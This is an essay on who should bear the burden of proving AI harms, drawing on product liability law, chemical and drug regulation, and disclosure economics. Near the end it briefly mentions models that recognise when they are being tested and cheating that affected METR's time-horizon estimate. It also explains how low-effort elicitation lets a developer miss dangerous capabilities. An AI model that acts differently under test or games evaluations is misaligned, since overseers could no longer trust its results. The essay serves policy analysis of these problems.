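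Spain and Argentina let judges allocate the burden of proof case by case. Under Article 217 of Spain's civil procedure code, claimants usually have to prove the facts their claim depends on, but the court must consider how available the evidence is to each party and how easily each could prove the point. The party with the burden loses if the fact remains doubtful, so the rule affects the burden of persuasion as well as the duty to produce evidence. Argentine lawyers developed a similar idea, "dynamic burdens of proof", largely in medical cases. Article 1735 of Argentina's civil and commercial code, in force since 2015, lets a judge decide who must prove fault or due care according to which side is better placed to do so. A judge who considers it appropriate must warn the parties during the case, so that they can produce the evidence.

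In Argentina the man could ask the judge to make the developer prove that it had taken due care. The Argentine rule does not cover causation, which he would normally still have to prove. In Spain he could make the same argument about any disputed fact. But neither side can be sure beforehand what it will have to prove. A developer that doesn't know whether a court will demand its test records has less reason to keep good ones, though a cautious one might keep everything.

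Wright proposes that courts sometimes make both sides produce evidence on the same issue and give more credit to the side that cooperates. He mainly has constitutional cases in mind, but the chatbot claim also fits because each party knows part of what matters. The developer knows how the model performed for thousands of users, and the man knows what he typed, what he left out and why he went to bed. If neither side produced anything, Wright would have the side that ordinarily had the burden lose.

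### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has written several of these remedies into one law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly counts software as a product. It lets people claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property and data. They must prove a defect, their loss and that the defect caused the loss, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The preamble, as quoted by the National Law Review, justifies easing the claimant's task on the ground that manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person".

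The man's claim would proceed like this:

1. He presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The screenshot, his hospital records and a cardiologist's opinion might do.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, such as its tests on heart symptoms. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the material in an understandable form.
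3. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.
4. If it does comply, and the man still faces "excessive difficulties" because of technical complexity, he has to show only that a defect is likely. The court then presumes it. He can use the same route for causation.
5. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

A court can also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A calm, plausible but wrong answer about chest pain may not count as an obvious malfunction, so the fourth step could matter most to him.

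The fourth step helps more in courts with a higher ordinary standard of proof. In a court that asks whether a claim is more likely than not, showing that a defect is "likely" may be no easier than proving it. German courts normally require the judge to be convinced that a fact is true. If a German judge thought there was a 65 per cent chance that the chatbot was defective, the man would lose under the ordinary standard but could win through the presumption. This assumes that "likely" means just over a 50 per cent chance, which courts have yet to decide.

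The first step may be difficult, because disclosure under the Directive starts only once the claimant has gone to court. APIL, a British association of injury lawyers, says it is hard to show that software is defective without access to it, especially before a claim begins.

The Directive leaves the burden of proof on the claimant, but the law firm Jones Day argues in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* that the presumptions could significantly erode that principle in practice. Some defences put the burden of persuasion on the developer. For example, a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The test is objective, so a developer that chose not to look for defects gets no benefit from its ignorance. The defence should fail, for instance, if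 asking the product a thousand ordinary questions about chest pain would have revealed the defect.

### Dates and national laws

The Directive covers products first marketed or used in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only those launched after 9 December, which left a one-day gap because the old rules apply only to products marketed before 9 December. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026, but some guides, including Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), still gave the old date months later. A chatbot launched before the new rules apply stays under the old ones, but Jones Day notes that a substantial modification or update may bring it under the new rules.

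National parliaments had until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and many were running late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and reported no public progress in five countries, including Spain. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland did not count Lithuania as finished and expected numerous countries to miss the deadline. Germany published its law on 27 October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that the Austrian government still hadn't put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. The delay matters because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law puts it into effect.

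The national laws also differ on evidence. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and product safety authorities. This could include a company that supplied the chatbot's training data. If a third party refuses, the court may penalise it but can't presume a defect, because that presumption applies only to the defendant. For secrets such as source code and training data, the court can appoint an independent expert, and at first only the other side's lawyers see the results.

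Denmark's draft lets courts make a defendant compile new documents from existing information. Finland's draft, Inside Privacy reports, lets courts order only how a party presents existing evidence, and it rules out fines for refusing. Finland and Sweden have proposed softer wording than "excessive difficulties". Reed Smith thinks this may conflict with the Directive, which generally forbids countries to adopt stricter or more lenient rules.

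None of this applies in Great Britain, which still uses a 1987 law based on the old European rules. The Law Commission, which advises on reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation in October 2026 as part of its *Product liability* project. It provisionally proposes covering AI systems and creating a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems, presume a breach of duty if the defendant refused, and in some cases presume a causal link between a proven fault and what the AI system did. It could have helped people with losses that the product rules don't cover, such as losing out on a job because of a discriminatory system. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*,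 dates the formal withdrawal to the second half of 2025, during a drive to cut regulation. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that centre-right members thought the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk, was enough.

### Deciding before anyone is hurt

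Courts apply all these rules after an injury, and the injury itself provides much of the initial evidence. The man's damaged heart and his screenshot make it plausible that something was wrong with the chatbot. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release has no accident to reason from. If it had to make a plausible case before it could demand evidence, as claimants must under the Directive, it might never be able to ask about dangers that no one has seen yet.

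A lawsuit also has two adversaries, and a presumption settles the dispute between them even if the truth never comes out. The developer might prefer paying the man to disclosing embarrassing test results, in which case he is compensated but the next user with chest pain learns nothing. A regulator needs the evidence itself and can refuse permission until the developer produces it, which gives the developer a stronger reason to disclose than a single claim for damages does. But refusal also affects people outside the dispute, including patients whom the chatbot might have sent to hospital in time.

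Having to pay compensation may also do little to reduce the worst risks. A developer can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and people killed in one can't sue for themselves. Courts look for the cause of one past event, while a regulator has to estimate how a system will behave with millions of users. An inference that is fair to one claimant may therefore be a poor basis for that estimate.

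## Regulators that require firms to test their own products

Regulators of chemicals and medicines also have to decide before anyone gets hurt, and governments have tried several ways of making firms supply the evidence. Their experience tests premise 4, that a duty on the developer will produce reliable evidence. For example, if a company wants to sell a new solvent for cleaning floors, the law that applies determines whether anyone studies its health effects before people breathe it in.

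### The American chemicals law of 1976

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 so that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could gather information about industrial chemicals and control those that posed an unreasonable risk. A company planning to make a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days before production began and hand over any test results it had, but it did not normally have to run any tests. Companies generally did not test voluntarily, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

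EPA staff filled the gap by comparing the solvent's molecular structure with those of chemicals already tested. The agency thought this method more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger, but based that view on limited validation studies. The method was weak at predicting general health effects and depended on finding a similar chemical with good data. After the review, the company could also expand production or sell the solvent for new uses, usually without telling EPA.

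About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979. To make a company test one of them, the agency first had to establish three things:

1. The chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or companies made it in substantial quantities and a lot of it could reach people or the environment.
2. Existing data were not enough to determine or predict its effects.
3. Testing was necessary to get the data.

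EPA therefore often needed evidence of risk before it could require testing. It could instead rely on quantity and exposure, which are easier to establish than toxicity, but it still had to write a formal rule that would survive a challenge in court. In 1990 GAO's *Toxic Substances* put the average time from proposing a test rule to finalising it at more than two years, and EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) counted results for 22 chemicals, 13 of which EPA had assessed. By 2005 the agency had ordered tests on fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals.

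The law was probably not the only cause. In 1990 GAO also criticised poor attendance at the committee that recommended chemicals for testing, and said the programme lacked overall objectives and a strategy. From 1998, EPA tried persuasion instead, and chemical companies agreed to provide basic data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. That was many more than EPA had covered by rule, but the industry did not agree to provide testing for 300 of the chemicals originally on the list.

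Even with good data, EPA had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before it could restrict it. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2013), EPA had by then banned or limited only five existing chemicals or classes of chemical, and a court had reversed its 1989 rule on asbestos. The court thought EPA had not adequately justified a ban over milder measures. Scientists had already studied asbestos for decades, so EPA's main difficulty was meeting its burden of persuasion, and a duty to test would not have helped.

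Congress amended the Act in 2016. EPA can now order tests without first finding that a chemical may be risky, and a new chemical cannot go on sale until the agency has reached a decision on it. The solvent company still does not have to run a standard set of tests before it notifies EPA, but the agency can restrict or block the solvent if it has too little information. The amendments also set deadlines, and GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA had missed most of them since 2016, partly because it had not planned its workforce well. More evidence takes more work to review, and EPA did not have enough staff with the right skills.

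### Wagner's explanation for the missing evidence

In *Commons Ignorance* (2004), the law professor Wendy Wagner blames environmental law itself for the shortage of evidence. She adapts the parable of a shared pasture that farmers ruin by adding too many cows. In her version, the pasture's managers don't know whether it has 12 cows or 120. The cows' owners know, but they keep the number to themselves, insist that the cows are fertilising the grass, and attack any research that suggests otherwise.

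Wagner argued that most American environmental laws did not require companies to find out what harm their activities might cause. A company that found harm and reported it could expect fines and tighter restrictions, so it had reason to stay ignorant. She thought that whoever creates a risk and profits from it should have to produce the evidence, and cited Calabresi's work on accidents in support. She proposed standard information requirements, rewards for companies that produced good information, penalties for hiding it or for attacking sound public research without good reason, and more public money for government science.

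The record of the 1976 Act fits her account well. She also acknowledged exceptions, such as pesticides, whose makers had to run prescribed toxicity tests to get or keep their products on the market. But requiring firms to test their products would not remove all the ignorance she described. She complained that nobody knew the quality of most American air, water and land, or how much industrial activity an ecosystem could bear. Those facts depend on thousands of companies together, so no single company can discover them by testing its own product.

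### "No data, no market" in Europe

The European Union adopted something close to the first part of Wagner's remedy in its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007. Companies must register any chemical they make in or import into the EU in amounts of a tonne or more a year, and cannot sell it otherwise. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2009) contrasted this with the American law, which generally left EPA to get the data.

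The solvent company would go through these steps:

1. It asks the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) whether another company has registered the same chemical. If so, they share data and costs.
2. It assembles a dossier whose contents depend on tonnage. At one tonne it mostly needs basic properties and short laboratory tests. At 10 tonnes it adds short animal studies and a safety assessment, at 100 tonnes longer studies and tests for harm to unborn young, and at 1,000 tonnes further work on reproduction and long-term effects.
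3. For the larger animal studies, it sends ECHA a proposal and waits for approval before testing.
4. ECHA checks that the dossier is complete, and the company can start selling.
5. ECHA may later pick the dossier for a compliance check, which examines whether the data are good enough.

Food Packaging Forum's *REACH* reports that companies had registered 21,551 chemicals by May 2018, the final deadline for chemicals already on the market. CosmeticOBS's *REACH* (2018) reports that 13,620 companies made nearly 90,000 registrations. The number of chemicals registered is far higher than EPA's fewer than 200, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because EPA's counts chemicals it ordered companies to test, whereas a REACH dossier can rely on old studies or on comparisons with similar chemicals.

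Many dossiers fell short when officials examined them. ECHA had completed 1,130 checks on larger-volume dossiers by the end of 2013, and *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers* reports that 69 per cent of the dossiers checked failed. In 2016, 183 checks led to 168 requests for missing information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). In 2017 ECHA asked for more data in 151 of 222 cases, or 68 per cent. ECHA chose some of these dossiers because they looked doubtful or concerned worrying chemicals, so the figures probably overstate the failure rate for all dossiers.

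German authorities screened dossiers for chemicals made in amounts above 1,000 tonnes. *REACH Compliance*, from the German environment ministry (BMUV), reports that 58 per cent of the 1,814 dossiers the authorities could evaluate were non-compliant. Most of these lacked adequate information on only one or two of the effects they had to cover. For the 100 to 1,000 tonne band, Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2020) counts individual data entries instead of whole dossiers. On average, 24 per cent of entries failed and 31 per cent passed, and the reviewers could not reach a conclusion on many of the others.

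Failure rates for whole dossiers can make the data sound worse than they are. If each dossier had ten entries, each with an independent 8 per cent chance of falling short, 57 per cent of dossiers would contain at least one failure. But a missing study may still be an important one. Food Packaging Forum reports that the gaps found in ECHA's first ten years of checks mostly concerned harm to unborn young, genetic damage, reproduction and long-term harm to aquatic life. Some of these studies are expensive and use many animals, so companies might leave them out to save money or spare animals. They might also, as Wagner would predict, want to avoid results that could lead to restrictions.

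ECHA refuses few registrations. In 2025 it issued 13,600 positive registration decisions and 151 negative ones, a refusal rate of about 1 per cent, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It refuses when data are missing or the company hasn't paid the fee, so a dossier can pass even if it relies on a study of the wrong material. The substance can then stay on sale for years while ECHA asks for a better study. CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* reports that ECHA issued 1,198 decisions between 2021 and 2025 requesting 6,693 missing items.

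The missing data have slowed decisions about which chemicals are dangerous. By 2024 ECHA had screened about 6,000 chemicals and thought some 1,900 might need controls. IEU Monitoring (2024) reports that for more than two-thirds of those, the agency first needed more data to confirm the hazard. REACH produced far more evidence than the 1976 Act, but the largest gaps were often in the data the agency most needed.

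REACH also separates two burdens that writers on AI tend to merge, the burden of producing evidence and the burden of proving the case. Companies must produce evidence for nearly every chemical above a tonne a year, but to restrict one, the authorities normally have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk. Only for chemicals on a short list of very dangerous substances must a company apply for permission and show either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

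### How the United States approves medicines

American drug law requires a company to produce evidence about a new drug and to convince the regulator, the FDA, before selling it. From 1938, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling after a waiting period unless the FDA objected. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the US market by repeatedly asking its American distributor for better evidence. In 1962 Congress required companies to show through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that their drugs worked, and to wait for the FDA's approval.

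The company, which the FDA calls the sponsor, pays for laboratory and animal studies and then asks the FDA to let it begin trials in people. It normally runs small trials for safety, medium-sized ones to find a dose, and large ones to show that the drug works. The FDA can comment on the design of the large trials before they start. The sponsor then submits its results and data on individual patients. FDA statisticians re-run the main analyses and try others, while inspectors visit some of the trial sites.

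Patient data can change a regulator's conclusion. Suppose 200 people take a drug and 50 drop out because of side effects. Of the 150 who finish, 90 recover, and the company reports a success rate of 60 per cent. Among 200 people on a dummy pill, nobody drops out and 90 recover, or 45 per cent. An official who saw only the summary would conclude that the drug worked. One with the patient records could count everyone who started, and would find that 45 per cent recovered in both groups.

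FDA reviewers also see trials that the company never published, unlike doctors who rely on journals. But the company still chooses what to study and in whom, and even a large trial can miss a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000. The FDA can do this much checking partly because, since 1992, companies have paid fees that cover much of the cost of its reviews. The fees pay for the staff that the EPA lacked, though critics worry that they make the FDA too close to the industry.

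| | US chemicals law, 1976 | US chemicals law since 2016 | REACH | US drug approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers testing | EPA's findings on risk or exposure | EPA's order | Tonnage | The wish to sell the drug |
| Standard data required | None | None | Yes, rising with tonnage | Agreed types of study, adapted to the drug |
| Check before sale | Review of a notice | EPA's decision on a new chemical | Completeness of the dossier | Re-analysis of the data |
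| Who usually loses if the evidence is inconclusive | EPA | The company for new chemicals, EPA for old ones | The authorities, except for listed substances | The company |

### Rules that produce the wrong information

A duty to supply information can produce that information and still achieve little. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* examines American rules that make companies or agencies publish environmental information. A 1986 law created the best known, the Toxics Release Inventory, under which companies report their releases of certain toxic chemicals each year. Reported releases fell, and lawyers and officials treated the inventory as a model for other fields. According to the article, later schemes mostly failed to change behaviour or inform the public, and they generated "too much of the wrong kind of information".

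The article attributes the failures of disclosure to what happens between publication and action. Disclosure to investors can work because professionals look for the information and trade on it at once. Few people search for data on a nearby factory, and those who do may need an expert to interpret them, so the data mainly benefit organisations that already have analysts. In California, shoppers often ignore the cancer warnings that state law requires. Rules with legal consequences worked better than those that relied on persuasion or market pressure.

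This is a serious problem for Wagner's remedy, but it does not apply equally to all three regimes. The article's definition covers rules under which nothing further depends on what the information contains. It explicitly excludes data that a company submits to get a permit, so drug trials fall outside it. The FDA decides what evidence it needs, reads it, and refuses approval if the evidence is bad. The critique therefore applies much better to a rule that only requires AI developers to publish system cards than to a licensing system. REACH falls somewhere between, because ECHA needs the dossiers for its decisions but checks most of them only for completeness.

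Confidentiality can also keep information from people who could use it. GAO found that about 95 per cent of notices for new chemicals under the 1976 Act contained information the company claimed was confidential. EPA lacked the staff to challenge many of these claims. State officials who wanted this information to plan for accidents at chemical plants generally could not see it.

### What testing costs, and who can afford it

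In 1998 EPA estimated that a basic set of screening tests cost roughly $200,000 per chemical. A company that sells 1,000 tonnes a year could recover that by adding $200 to the price of each tonne for one year, while a company that sells 10 tonnes would have to add $20,000. Testing medicines costs far more. For drugs the FDA had recently approved, Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median cost of a trial supporting approval was $19 million.

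Large established firms can therefore gain from testing duties they complain about. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that FDA regulation had greatly reduced the research productivity of small American drug companies, while large ones lost less and gained from weaker competition. Another economist, Sam Peltzman, argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching patients. Others have replied that the decline began before 1962, so the law may account for only part of it.

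REACH softens the effect on small firms in two ways. Companies that make less of a chemical need to submit less data, and companies that make the same chemical submit together. By October 2017, according to ECHA's *Registration Statistics*, 50,500 of 54,019 registrations belonged to joint submissions, which also spare animals from duplicate tests. Even so, large companies had made 86 per cent of the registrations, so they had most of the experience of complying. This doesn't show that REACH drove small firms out, because the deadline for small quantities was still seven months away and large companies make more chemicals anyway.

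For AI, how serious this objection is depends on which developers the duty covers. For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, a few million dollars on tests would add about 1 per cent to the cost. For a start-up that adapts an open-weight model for dentists, the same bill could put it out of business. A duty that rises with some measure of scale, as REACH's requirements rise with tonnage, would spare the start-up. But AI companies could share costs less easily than chemical companies do. One study of ethanol serves two factories that make it, while two language models need separate tests even if their developers share the test questions.

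### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson from the 1976 Act concerns what triggers the duty to test. A regulator that must show a model may be dangerous before it can ask for test results would be in EPA's position or a worse one. A university toxicologist could buy a solvent and study it without the maker's help, but nobody outside the company can do the same with an unreleased model. REACH avoided the problem by using tonnage, which doesn't indicate toxicity but is easy to measure and gives a rough idea of how many people might be exposed. For AI, training compute or the number of users could serve as similar triggers, though they might miss a small model trained on dangerous material, as tonnage can miss a very toxic chemical made in small amounts.

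Drug regulators' re-analysis of patient records also seems transferable to AI in principle. The counterpart of a patient record is the transcript of each test, including the failed and abandoned ones, and a regulator with those transcripts could score the answers again itself. It would need staff who can do this, and EPA's missed deadlines suggest that staffing should be settled early.

Agreed test protocols are the largest difference. For chemicals, governments work through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to publish test guidelines that specify details such as which animals to use, for how long and what to measure. Separate rules on good laboratory practice govern how a laboratory keeps its records. In 2025 ECHA requested 12 audits of studies, 11 of them chosen at random. The German reviewers could fail so many dossiers because they had agreed standards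 to check them against. Two of the most common faults were testing a material that didn't match the registered chemical and not following the appropriate guideline.

Nobody could calculate a comparable failure rate for AI safety tests. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR counted cheating, and there was no accepted rule for doing so. Drug regulators can use randomised trials, a broadly accepted way to find out whether a treatment works, but pre-release tests of AI models have no established link to what happens after release. Developers also revise models repeatedly, whereas a chemical's properties stay the same after registration. Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which a chemical cannot do.

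Protocols take continuing work even in a mature field. ECHA contributed to 12 test guidelines in 2025, including a revision of a reproductive toxicity study already in use. Wagner complained that American law excused companies from helping to develop such methods and left regulators to struggle with them. The same arrangement would be worse for AI, because the people who build the newest models have much of the practical knowledge about testing them. A regulator that collected transcripts before anyone had agreed on protocols could at least catch a developer that had scored its own tests generously, but it could not learn from them how the model would have answered questions the developer never asked.

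## Why a firm may choose not to test

Premise 4 assumes that a developer with a duty to hand over test results will run tests. The duty can make this less likely, because a company that must reveal whatever it finds may prefer not to test.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modelled this choice in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, many firms each sell a different product that may harm its buyers. A firm doesn't know at first how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out, and testing costs some firms less than others. Buyers know how dangerous such products are on average but can't see whether a particular firm has tested. A firm that has tested must publish the result under mandatory disclosure but can withhold it under voluntary disclosure.

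If firms must disclose their test results, buyers conclude that a firm that discloses nothing doesn't know how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, such a firm may be hiding a bad result, so buyers pay less for its product. Testing is therefore worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure, because the firm can hide a bad result if it tests, and buyers will suspect it of hiding one if it doesn't.

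### What a firm gains from testing

Suppose buyers will pay 100 for a product they know to be safe and 20 for one they know to be dangerous. If half of all products are dangerous, buyers will pay 60 for one that nobody has tested.

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that doesn't test sells its product for 60. A firm that tests has to publish the result, so it gets 100 half the time and 20 the other half. That also averages 60, but the firm has to pay for the test, so no firm tests, however cheap the test is.

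Suppose disclosure is voluntary and buyers expect every firm to test. They assume a silent firm has found a danger, so they offer it only 20. A firm that tests gets 100 if the result is good and 20 if it hides a bad result, an average of 60 before the cost of the test. Testing therefore pays whenever it costs less than 40.

Buyers might instead expect nobody to test. Silence is then worth 60, and a firm that tests gets either 100 or 60.

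| Rule and buyers' expectation | Price if the firm doesn't test | Average price if it tests | Firm tests if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Voluntary, buyers expect no testing | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Voluntary, buyers expect testing | 20 | 60 | 40 |

A test that costs 30 could therefore become normal in one industry and never catch on in another, depending on what buyers expect.

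When only some firms test, voluntary disclosure lets a firm hide bad results. If half of them test, buyers will pay about 47 for a product whose maker discloses nothing, so a firm that knows its product is dangerous can stay silent and sell it for more than twice what informed buyers would pay. Polinsky and Shavell describe such firms as riding on the coattails of firms that don't know whether their products are dangerous. Mandatory disclosure would expose the firms hiding bad results. Either rule can be better for society overall, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which.

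In their full model, mandatory disclosure reduces testing but doesn't end it, because a firm that knows the risk can set a more profitable price. The firm still tends to test too little, since buyers get some of the benefit. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the firm's gain from a test is half of society's gain, so it would not run a test that costs $6 million and is worth $10 million to society.

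### When the seller pays for the harm

The two rules have the same effect under strict liability, where the firm pays for any harm its product causes. In the example, a dangerous product is worth 80 less than a safe one because the buyer expects to suffer that much harm. If the firm has to pay for the harm, the buyer will pay 100 for any product, tested or not. The firm then pays out 80 on each dangerous product and keeps an average of 60 per product. Publishing a test result changes neither the price nor the compensation.

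The firm may still want to test for its own use. Suppose it can remove the danger from a product for 50. Repairing every product would leave it with 50 on each, less than the average of 60 it gets by repairing none. If it tests first, it can repair only the dangerous half and keep an average of 75, so testing is worthwhile whenever it costs less than 15 per product. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the firm uses what it learns to set a price that reflects the risk.

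Under ordinary negligence law, a firm that takes proper care in making the product pays nothing, so buyers bear the harm and the firm again has an incentive to stay ignorant.

Strict liability would solve less of the problem for AI than it does in the model, which assumes that the firm pays for all the harm it causes. A large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer before it had paid for all the harm, and people can't claim compensation for harm they can't trace to its system.

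The model also assumes that buyers are the people at risk. A software company choosing a coding model may pay the same whether or not the model could help someone make a virus, because the victims would mostly be strangers. The developer would then lose little by staying silent about that risk. Voluntary disclosure would lose its main advantage over mandatory disclosure, which is that it encourages testing.

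### Adding a duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control what firms find out, it should also make them disclose what they find. But a regulator doesn't know which tests are worth their cost. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. They require mattress manufacturers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not to find out whether the smoke is poisonous.

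A disclosure duty therefore needs a duty to test to a stated standard and a penalty for not testing. The size of the penalty depends on how much a bad result would cost the firm. In the example, a firm that tests under mandatory disclosure loses only the cost of the test, so if the test costs 10, an expected penalty above 10 is enough to make the firm test.

If the regulator also bans products that fail, a dangerous product earns nothing, and a firm that tests earns an average of 50 before paying for the test. The expected penalty for not testing must then be above 20. If the regulator catches only half the firms that don't test, the fine must be above 40. The penalty has to rise with the amount a firm would lose from a bad result. Drug regulators avoid this calculation by banning the sale of untested drugs.

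The regulator must also be able to tell who has tested. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this at least some of the time, because it can question people under oath and demand documents. But a company can run an informal trial and write nothing down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that developers have a "perverse incentive" to suppress records of danger unless documentation is required and outsiders scrutinize it. If developers had to document how they manage risk, and courts and the public could read the documents, a missing test would be visible.

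### Tort law and deliberate ignorance

Criminal law already has a rule against choosing not to know. A courier who suspects there are drugs in a suitcase can't escape conviction by deliberately not opening it. *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) explains that people would otherwise have an incentive to commit crimes while keeping themselves ignorant.

Tort law is weaker on this point. Wendy Wagner has argued that the law itself causes gaps in evidence, first about products and later about environmental law. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) reported that no toxicity research existed for more than 80 per cent of chemicals on sale. Someone who developed cancer after using one of these chemicals had to produce research linking the cancer to the chemical. The claim usually failed if the manufacturer had done no research, whereas a study by the manufacturer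 could be the claimant's best evidence.

She proposed linking liability to testing. If a manufacturer had not run basic tests, a claimant would only have to show that they had been exposed to the product and had a serious illness that it might plausibly have caused. The court would then presume that the product caused the illness unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. A manufacturer that had run basic tests would face the ordinary rules. One that had run a full set of the best available tests, published them and found little risk would be immune, even if later research showed that the product was harmful. She suggested giving industry five to ten years' notice.

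Wagner acknowledged that in the middle tier, a manufacturer whose basic tests gave a worrying result would have little legal reason to run better ones, since most claimants would still be unable to prove their case. She accepted this weakness because she thought it was more important for companies to know exactly what the law required.

Alexandra Lahav, another American law professor, proposed in *The Knowledge Remedy* that courts make defendants pay for the missing research. Her main example is the chemical company DuPont, which used a substance called C8 to make Teflon and discharged it into a river that supplied drinking water. DuPont had known since the 1980s that C8 might cause cancer. Managers discussed the risk and decided not to study it further because C8 was so useful and profitable. Residents sued, but DuPont controlled the only laboratory that could test blood for C8.

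A West Virginia court ordered DuPont to pay for blood tests. An appeal court reversed the order, reasoning that each side must pay to prove its own case. DuPont later settled and agreed to spend $107 million on an independent study. If the study found a probable link between C8 and a disease, DuPont would no longer dispute that C8 could cause that disease. If it found none, the residents would give up their claims. Researchers collected blood samples and information from about 69,000 people and found links to some of the diseases they studied. About 3,500 people then sued.

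Lahav argues that the appeal court confused discovery, which makes a party show information it already has, with the knowledge remedy, which makes a wrongdoer pay to create information that doesn't yet exist. For the remedy, she would require evidence of wrongdoing and a problem of proof, which usually arises because the parties have unequal information and neither has an incentive to do the research.

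Wagner (2023) builds on this remedy in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*. She argues that a corporation may find it cheaper to control the research on a harmful activity than to stop the activity. She therefore wants liability rules to make corporations disclose what they know about widespread harm and rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning or may be distorting. She writes mainly about chemicals and proposes the knowledge remedy as one way to get the research done.

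These proposals could help the man whose chatbot mistook his heart attack for indigestion, if the developer had run no relevant tests. Under a version of Wagner's 1997 rule, the court could presume that basic testing on heart symptoms would have revealed the fault. If there was also evidence of wrongdoing, such as ignored complaints about medical answers, the court could use Lahav's remedy to make the developer pay independent researchers to test the model on thousands of descriptions of chest pain. This would take much less time than the C8 study, provided the developer had kept a copy of the model.

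Wagner's immunity for thorough testing fits AI less well because there are no agreed protocols to define "thorough". A developer that could earn permanent immunity would also have no reason to keep testing as the model changed and people found new uses for it.

### Testing at AI companies

The best-known complaint is that companies allow too little time for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers had only days for a newer model, o3. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter, and that both staff and outside groups had less time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one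 tester called the approach "reckless" and that some researchers said the company no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons.

These accounts come from unnamed people. When a journalist asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety policy. Less time also doesn't always mean less testing, because a company can automate tests, run many at once, and reuse work on a very similar earlier model. But some tests can't go much faster. To find out whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, for example, evaluators have to wait while beginners do the work.

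The newspaper's sources blamed competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. Competitive pressure is a different reason not to test from fear of a bad result, and in Polinsky and Shavell's model it is part of the cost of testing. If each week of delay costs a developer $20 million, a ten-week test costs $200 million, plus staff and computing. A duty to test would offset this cost more easily if it also bound the developer's competitors, because none of them could then gain by skipping the test.

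A developer can also test without learning much if it puts little effort into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out a system's full ability. Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous cyberattack but succeeds in only one attempt in twenty. Testers who try ten times have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, while those who try a hundred times have a chance of over 99 per cent. A developer that stops after ten failures can truthfully report that the model failed every time. The UK AI Security Institute's warning about low-budget cyber tests therefore matters for a disclosure duty.

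Safety rules can make this worse by attaching consequences to a discovery. Some developers' own policies call for stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. If the safeguards apply only after a test shows that ability, the developer pays for them only if it looks hard enough to find it. A rule can avoid this by requiring the safeguards unless thorough tests rule the ability out. The developer then has a reason to make the other ninety attempts, because ten failed attempts would not be enough to avoid the safeguards.

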